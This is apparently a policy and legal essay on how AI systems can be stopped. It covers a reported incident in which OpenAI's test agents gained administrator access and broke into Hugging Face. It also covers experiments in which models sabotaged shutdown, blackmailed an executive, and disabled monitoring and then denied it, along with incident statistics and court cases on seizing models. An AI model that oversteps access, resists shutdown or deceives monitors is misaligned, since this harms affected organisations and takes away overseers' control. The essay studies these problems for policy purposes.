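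OpenAI at first thought the agents were trying to get the test answers. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

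Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected a series of suspicious signals, and its security team stopped the intrusion into its systems by cutting off network access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the agents' recorded actions from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face could tell from the logs that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says it did not know which model was involved. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but no authority could have ordered the developer to stop, because nobody, including OpenAI, knew that OpenAI was the developer.

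OpenAI had received a warning much earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service and took it offline. It resumed the security tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

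On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report says the company linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Attribution came four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, a week after the attack ended and 23 days after the first alert.

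Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face did not stop them at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service. OpenAI ended the active tests soon after it investigated that day's alert. It did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. An authority that had to coordinate several companies would probably need longer, since OpenAI was stopping its own models on systems it managed.

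OpenAI has since sped up how it stops its systems. In August it introduced a rule to halt a flagged process if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November OpenAI said a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Hugging Face's logs contain about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds, so on average the agents would have taken one or two more actions in 35 seconds. Most of the work happened in a single day, but even if all of it had, they would have taken only about seven. By this rough estimate, a 35-second stop is fast enough for an attack like this one, provided somebody gives the order. In June the staff on call saw an alert and chose not to order a stop. The 30-minute rule deals with that problem better, because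 a process stops unless someone decides it may continue.

### Whether models interfere with shutdown

The agents in OpenAI's technical report broke rules to do well on a test, not to stay switched on. But the two aims can be related, because an agent cannot finish its task once someone has turned it off. Researchers predicted long ago that a system pursuing almost any goal would have some reason to keep running.

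The philosopher Elliott Thornley has formalized this intuition in theorems. The theorems show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get it pressed, even if they have to give up something they value. Patience makes an agent more useful, but it can also strengthen the agent's incentive to interfere with the button.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has suggested making shutdown an AI system's main goal and useful work its second. A system too weak to reach the main goal would do useful work, while one strong enough to escape its controls would switch itself off. The weakness of this idea, Perez notes, is that developers would then have to stop building stronger systems.

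In experiments, AI models have resisted being shut down or replaced, as predicted. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank a user's instructions. In a separate Anthropic study, leading models in a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs when they faced being replaced.

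These figures do not show how often models resist in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the dilemmas to put models under pressure and the models often suspect that they are being tested. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, but its rate of about 16% is still too high for a system that controls anything important.

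Stopping an AI agent should not depend on its cooperation. Telling a model to accept shutdown is not enough, so the control has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Evidence of what the agent did has to be protected in the same way. In some experiments, models disabled their monitoring and then denied it, so an authority that relies on an agent's own records may learn of the danger too late.

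Gradual drift is probably a more common problem than open resistance. An agent takes steps that each look reasonable but together take it well beyond its task. One study found that a simple monitor could detect about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. That would leave time to intervene, but only if someone with the power to do so is watching the monitor.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

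Perez measured how often harmful AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80%. An apology, a later repair or a lawsuit did not count, and neither did withdrawing a product after the harm was complete. The other 241 systems stopped for the following reasons:

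- a private organisation's own decision, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016 (76)
- an order from a government agency (58)
- a court order (41)
- a cut-off by a platform or cloud provider (34)
- a technical mechanism built into the system (32)

The built-in "kill switch" was therefore the least common kind of stop. Courts and agencies together accounted for 99, or about two in five.

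Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. The remaining 632 could have been stopped if the missing legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) had been in place. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing it and ordering its withdrawal.

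The pattern reversed for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. Most of the 30 involved vehicles and robots, so they are weak evidence about software agents like OpenAI's. They still suggest that a regulator's power to order a stop will not help much if nobody has built a way to carry it out.

The study has serious limits. The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez resolved the disagreements by personal review and rules fixed in advance. Perez also checked 24 harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, which shows that both models can agree and be wrong.

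The split between authority and technology is the least secure result because it depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez instructed both models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and both cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, technology would be missing in 375 cases and authority in 257. Perez's choice is reasonable, because a law can require platforms to remove a deepfake even if no filter reliably catches it beforehand.

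The database also contains only harms that someone reported. If an engineer switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, the case will probably never appear, so 80% is not an estimate for AI in general. Only two of the 1,213 cases involve resistance to shutdown. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco in 2022. Cruise said the car was looking for a safer place to pull over.

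### Orders that cross borders

A court may know who runs a system and still be unable to stop it abroad. Courts took different approaches to this problem in two cases about Google's search results.

In Google v. Equustek (2017), Equustek, a Canadian technology company, accused its former distributor Datalink of selling Equustek's products as its own and using Equustek's trade secrets. Datalink left British Columbia, ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages, but only from its Canadian search site, and Datalink moved its offers to new pages. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The court reasoned that a narrower order would not have prevented the harm, since most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada.

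The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in Google v. CNIL (2019), which concerned people's right to have certain links removed from searches for their names. The French data-protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for not removing such links from every version of its search engine. The court held that EU law requires search engines to remove the links only within the EU and to at least seriously discourage people there from finding them through other versions. It left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

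The difference arises partly because most countries forbid selling stolen designs but disagree on how to balance privacy against access to information. By that reasoning, a worldwide order would suit an agent that is breaking into computers, which is a crime almost everywhere, but would be harder to justify for a chatbot whose answers are illegal in only some countries.

Foreign courts may also refuse to enforce a worldwide order. After the Canadian ruling, a federal court in California declared the order unenforceable in the United States, but a court in British Columbia kept it in force. Google had business in both countries, so it could not simply ignore either court.

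Clearview AI had much less to lose by ignoring foreign orders. The American company built a face-recognition service from billions of photos collected online. In October 2022 the French authority fined it €20 million and told it to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it had. In 2023 the authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it complied. The Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU data-protection law did not apply to it.

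American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines, so European authorities have few ways to make Clearview pay. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands not to use the service and said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Directors who travel to Europe might take personal liability more seriously than another fine on the company.

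A lawsuit in Clearview's own country had more effect. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed not to sell its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. An authority that wants to stop a foreign AI system may therefore do better to persuade an authority in the developer's country to act, though that takes time and only works if the two countries' laws are similar enough.

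Clearview also argued that it could not tell from a public photo whether someone lived in France. Anthropic had a similar problem determining its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone. Whether a national order has worldwide effects or none can thus depend on whether the company obeys it.

Companies have sometimes coordinated across borders without being ordered to. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant said the group could not force its members to do anything because they would have left. Voluntary cooperation might work against an AI agent that threatens everyone, but it might work less well if one member earns money from the agent.

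### Software without an owner

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. It mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. In 2020 its developers gave up their ability to change or remove the main programs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars.

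Six users of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the source of cryptocurrency payments, sued the US Treasury for sanctioning it. In Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the service's unchangeable programs were not property that the Treasury could block under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody could control these programs or keep others from using them. The judges also observed that the programs had kept running despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

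This ruling concerns one statute and one unusual kind of software, and it did not protect the people involved. A Dutch court had already convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering. A government could still face the same problem with an AI agent that pays for its own servers in cryptocurrency after its creator has given up control.

Such an agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because a large model needs powerful chips and somebody owns them. A court could order the owner to switch off the server, or officers could seize it. But if the agent had rented servers in ten countries, authorities would have to find the servers in all ten before it moved.

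The Coreflood case of 2011 is a more encouraging precedent. Coreflood was a malicious program that stole passwords from infected computers, and the government did not know who was operating it. A federal court in Connecticut let officials replace the servers that controlled the program and send infected computers a command to stop it. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so officials had to keep repeating the command until the owners removed Coreflood. The order did not cover infected computers outside the United States.

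### The harm a sudden stop can do

Stopping a dangerous system can hurt people. In July 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions required. But the engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had not applied enough hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez uses the case to show that a stop must leave a system in a safe condition.

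The French hospital could manage for a night without its ordering agent. But if the same model also sorted emergency patients by urgency, the hospital would be in more trouble if the developer shut the model down to stop the faulty orders. Software failures have already caused such harm on a large scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

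Restoring services that an AI has disrupted can also take time. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computing. After the agent was switched off, the plants would need days to return to full capacity. This is a realistic concern for countries that depend on desalination. In September 2026, a bloom of bacteria unrelated to AI shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

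An authority can reduce the harm by ordering the narrowest stop that works. For the hospital, that would mean cutting off the ordering agent's access to the supplier and the bank while leaving the emergency department's system running. Perez proposes emergency orders that would do this through cloud providers and model hosts. Each order would specify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and expire soon unless the authority showed it was still necessary. No law in force provides for such orders.

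Officials cannot always issue a narrow order, especially if they do not know which accounts an agent is using. Perez would therefore also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service during an AI shutdown, such as sorting emergency patients, authorising payments or supplying water. Existing rules on emergencies and business continuity do not require them to be able to do this without AI. Keeping staff trained for work that software normally does would be expensive and would usually look wasteful. But a regulator will find it much easier to order a shutdown if it knows that a hospital can manage without the model for two days.

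## Legal protection against wrongful seizure

Officials may exceed their powers when they stop an AI system, or they may stop it because they misunderstand it or want to punish its owner. An American owner can rely on the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. The closest thing to a test case is Anthropic's litigation over the "supply chain risk" label that the Pentagon gave it in 2026. The government did not seize any models, but two courts had to decide how much warning, evidence and legal authority it needed before acting against an AI developer on national security grounds.

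### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. Before officials act, they must normally tell the owner what they plan and why, and listen to the owner's response. Under Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a court weighs what the owner could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better procedure would burden the government. Officials may act first in a real emergency, for example if a suspected terrorist group would move its money after a warning.

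Anthropic got no hearing. On 27 February, when talks over its limits on military use failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic still had its models, so its legal case relied on the harm to its reputation and the loss of its right to compete for federal work. An owner whose weights the government had taken could point to the lost property.

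Judge Rita Lin's August ruling for Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), shows how a hearing can clear up a factual misunderstanding. The Pentagon's only analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. His main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic explained, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The two sides could have settled this point by letter in February.

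The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, which the company had to challenge in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought a chance to respond after the designation was enough because the government needed to act quickly. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude from its systems, though officials might reasonably stop new installations at once and remove old ones slowly.

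According to Anthropic's petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority also excused the missing procedure, reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Lin thought that fuller information might have changed his mind. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did reconsider the label and reaffirmed it on 3 June. This fits the majority's view, but it also suggests that a later hearing offers little protection if the department that made the decision reviews it.

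EU law normally requires an authority to state its exact grounds and give the company at least 10 working days to respond before restricting an AI system or general-purpose model. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. There is no fixed deadline for that later hearing, so a company could wait a long time.

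### Lack of authority or reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily. An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

The two Anthropic rulings differ largely because the two statutes do. The statute before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and Lin held that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. It concluded that Anthropic had manipulated how Claude worked by training it to refuse certain tasks. On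 that reading, a developer's safety training can itself justify excluding its model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She wrote that under the ruling a contractor must accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labeled a supply chain risk, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

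Lin also found the government's reasons inadequate. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures, but the record contained only a standard sentence saying that none were available. The wrong official assessed the risk, and did so one working day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

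Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic came closest to shutting the company down. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors that also supply Anthropic's computing power. If they had obeyed the ban, Anthropic could have lost the machines that run Claude. According to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*, a government lawyer told Lin in March that he knew of no authority for extending the ban to contractors' non-military work. The government later conceded the point.

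Lin set aside the first designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures, while leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government had appealed her preliminary order in April (AP, 2026), but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* found no further action in that case after the permanent injunction. The second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since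 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

An owner has far fewer grounds for a challenge if the government uses export controls, as it did against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Arena India's *How US quietly seized control of world's most powerful AI* (2026) explains that the export statute removes the courts' usual power to strike down a decision as arbitrary. A challenger must show that the order was unauthorised or unconstitutional. The government's poor reasons and shifting explanations, which helped Anthropic in California, would therefore count for little. The owner could still argue that remote use is not an export, because that argument concerns the government's authority. But in NRC v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court said that claims of this kind rarely succeed.

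Winning in court may not end a restriction. In Hornbeck v. Salazar (2010), companies that served offshore rigs challenged the Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium, which applied to water deeper than 500 feet and stopped work on 33 wells. Judge Martin Feldman blocked it because the Interior Department had not explained why the failure of one rig meant that all the others were dangerous. The department's report had also implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium, although several of them publicly disagreed with it. Three weeks later, the department issued a replacement order with a longer explanation. The new order restricted drilling by type of equipment instead of water depth, and it lasted until October.

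An order halting every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP because one of them had escaped a test would have the same weakness as the first moratorium. An agency that lost in court could probably fix the order by describing the dangerous feature more carefully. Owners would still benefit, because the agency would have to say what the danger was, but a developer might lose months of business in the meantime.

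### Freedom of speech

Anthropic's First Amendment claim concerned what the company had said, and neither court had to decide whether Claude's answers are speech. The government may end a contract but may not punish a supplier for criticising the government. Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin concluded that retaliation was the main purpose of the measures. The D.C. Circuit found instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

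The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for the measure it reviewed, which covers the Pentagon's own systems and the work contractors do for it. It is much less convincing for Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which went far beyond replacing a supplier. The D.C. Circuit did not review that ban, but Lin did, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to.

A developer that had stayed out of politics would need to argue that the model itself is protected speech. Code can be speech, but in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. Weights are harder to defend as speech than code, since nobody writes them line by line or reads them. A court would probably allow an order to stop a model because it breaks into computers, if the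 order went no further than necessary, but it would be far more suspicious of an order based on the political opinions in the model's output.

Outputs look more like speech because people read them, but it is unclear whether a chatbot expresses any message of its own. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech at an early stage of the case, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. That right may be the better argument for a model used by millions of people, although it would not protect instructions for a crime.

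### Limits on search and seizure

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant that specifies what officers may search and take. A warrant for "all computers" at an AI developer would be too broad in most investigations. The warrant would have to connect particular storage or records to the suspected crime.

The protection is weaker when officers copy the weights and leave the originals. The Supreme Court defines a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it, and in United States v. Gorshkov (2001) a federal judge held that copying computer files was not a seizure. The developer could argue that much of the value of secret weights comes from nobody else having them. Looking through the copy would still be a search.

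The government may also keep the data it copies and search it later for another purpose. In 2003, Army investigators copied the hard drives of an accountant, Stavros Ganias, and the government later searched the copies for evidence of a different crime. Three appeals judges found this unconstitutional. In 2016 the full court upheld his conviction because the investigators had acted in good faith, and it did not decide whether keeping and searching the copies was constitutional. Since no firm rule limits later uses of a developer's seized weights, the developer should ask the judge who issues the warrant to set limits.

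Regulators can sometimes inspect a business without a warrant. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court held that a hotel must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for its guest records before it faces a penalty for refusing. Closely regulated industries such as mining and gun dealing have less protection. If Congress created a licensing system for advanced AI, the government would have a better case for treating AI development as a closely regulated industry. These protections would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the Fable 5 letter involved no search or seizure.

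### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use. If officials confiscated a developer's weights and ran the model for the Pentagon, the developer would have a strong claim to compensation. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule covers movable goods, in that case raisins, as well as land.

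It is less clear whether the government would have to pay if it required developers to hand over a model's weights as a condition of releasing it, as Senator Josh Hawley's bill would. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Court allowed the government to use secret data that pesticide makers had submitted to register their products, as long as the makers knew the terms when they applied. But in Horne, the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop, and noted that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. Under these cases, the government's argument against paying is probably stronger for more dangerous models.

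Governments can often destroy dangerous property without paying the owner. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees. Owners have no right to use their property to injure others, and a state that had to pay for every hazard it removed might leave many in place. This rule is harder to apply to AI because the danger is usually in dispute. In TrinCo v. United States (2013), the government argued that it owed nothing for private timber its firefighters had burned to contain a wildfire. An appeals court let the owner sue because this defence requires an actual emergency and an imminent danger. A developer whose model turned out to be harmless could likewise argue that there was no such emergency.

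Temporary losses are harder to recover. In AmeriSource v. United States (2008), the government held a wholesaler's medicines as evidence against somebody else until they passed their expiry date. The wholesaler was innocent but received no compensation. A model held as evidence for two years would lose most of its value too, although the developer would normally have kept a copy. EU law also guarantees fair compensation when the state takes property, but the guarantee has a similar limit. In Booker Aquaculture (2003), the EU's Court of Justice allowed authorities to have diseased fish destroyed without paying the farmer.

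### What a customer can claim

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion had a contract for access and was building the model into its products, but its Canadian developers lost that access. Legion called the harm existential because competitors would keep advancing while it lacked access. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that Legion asked the court to set aside the directive limiting foreign access and planned to seek a preliminary order. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

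A customer's best claim is that the order was unauthorised. Legion first had to show that the government had caused its loss, because Anthropic had switched the model off, so it stressed that Anthropic had acted only under threat of penalties. The government could still have argued that the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff. The Canadian developers did not face that problem because the letter covered them directly. Legion also argued that Fable 5 was "informational material", which Harvard Law Review considers arguable. However, the exemption for such material comes from the sanctions statute, and the Commerce Department had relied on export law.

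Customers have weaker claims to a hearing or compensation. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's funding, because the withdrawal was aimed at the home and affected them only indirectly, although many would have to move. In Omnia v. United States (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output during the First World War, and a buyer with a valuable contract for steel got no compensation. By the same reasoning, Legion would have had trouble recovering its losses from the government. An EU customer faces a similar obstacle. Anyone challenging a Commission decision addressed to someone else usually has to show that it affects them individually, which is hard when a withdrawn model may have millions of users.

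Legion dropped its case in early July, so no judge ruled on any of this (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case might have survived the lifting of the order, because a defendant that voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must normally show that it is not reasonably likely to recur. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had already removed him from it. Lutnick had reserved the right to bring back the Fable 5 controls, which would have helped Legion. But a small company has little reason to keep paying for a test case once it has its model back.

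### Speed and fairness

Officials have a good argument for acting before a hearing when the danger moves quickly. A developer could copy a large model to another country in minutes, and an agent may attack hundreds of targets before a judge has read the papers. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the military. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military AI during an active conflict.

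Critics answer that secrecy and haste make mistakes more likely and retaliation easier to hide. Michael's error about Claude went uncorrected until Anthropic could answer it in court. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI. The question is fair, because the letter did not explain why it was necessary.

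Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of both arguments. In an essay published two days before the Fable 5 letter, he wrote that the government should be able to block a frontier model if it poses unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the letter, Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process that was also "fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted by Perez. These conditions would rule out a secret letter, but not settle how long an assessment may take or who chooses the assessor.

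Existing procedures and the main bill differ widely in how well they meet these conditions. The table includes 0Y521, a temporary export classification the government has traditionally used for new technology that needs urgent control.

| Procedure | Trigger | Evidence or approval | Time limit | Outside review | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 letter | Claimed risk of military-intelligence use | None published | None | Courts, but not for arbitrariness | Settled in private talks |
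| 0Y521 classification | Military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy | Commerce, Defense and State must agree | One year, renewable | Courts, but not for arbitrariness | Lapses unless renewed or replaced |
| Trade-secret seizure | Extraordinary circumstances | Sworn facts | Hearing within seven days | Judge, before and after | If the applicant fails to prove its case |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident | No standard of proof | None | Appeals court, after the order | No terms |

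A fair emergency procedure could still be fast. Federal judges can already approve search warrants by telephone, and the wiretapping statute lets officials start listening without a court order in certain emergencies if they apply to a judge within 48 hours. An AI law could similarly require officials to name the event that justified the stop and put their evidence in writing. A judge with access to secret material would then decide within days whether the stop could continue. Before the Fable 5 letter, officials telephoned Anthropic and waited more than four hours, so they probably had time to write down their reasons.

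The judge would need technical help from someone independent of the agency and the developer, because both have an interest in the outcome. Without that help, the judge might defer to the government, and a short hearing would then add little protection.

A time limit matters because an agency has no reason to hurry while its order stays in force. But the limit can become a formality if the agency keeps renewing the order. The Energy Department kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement by repeatedly renewing 90-day emergency orders. The D.C. Circuit struck down an order for the plant and refused on 4 December to reconsider (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). A better rule would require new evidence each time an agency renews a stop.

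The order should also specify what the developer must fix. Otherwise a company that wants its model back may restrict it more than safety requires. News Arena India cites one small experiment in which the returned Fable 5 completed only three of twelve tasks that would have been routine before. With a published standard, a developer could stop adding restrictions once the model complied.

Finally, someone has to bear the cost of a mistake. A company that obtains a trade-secret seizure must post security, and it owes damages if the seizure was wrongful or excessive. The government gave Anthropic no such guarantee in June, and the Administrative Procedure Act would not have let the company or its customers recover lost income. Congress could provide compensation when a court later finds an order unjustified. Officials might hesitate in a real emergency if their own agency had to pay, so the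 money should probably come from a general fund.
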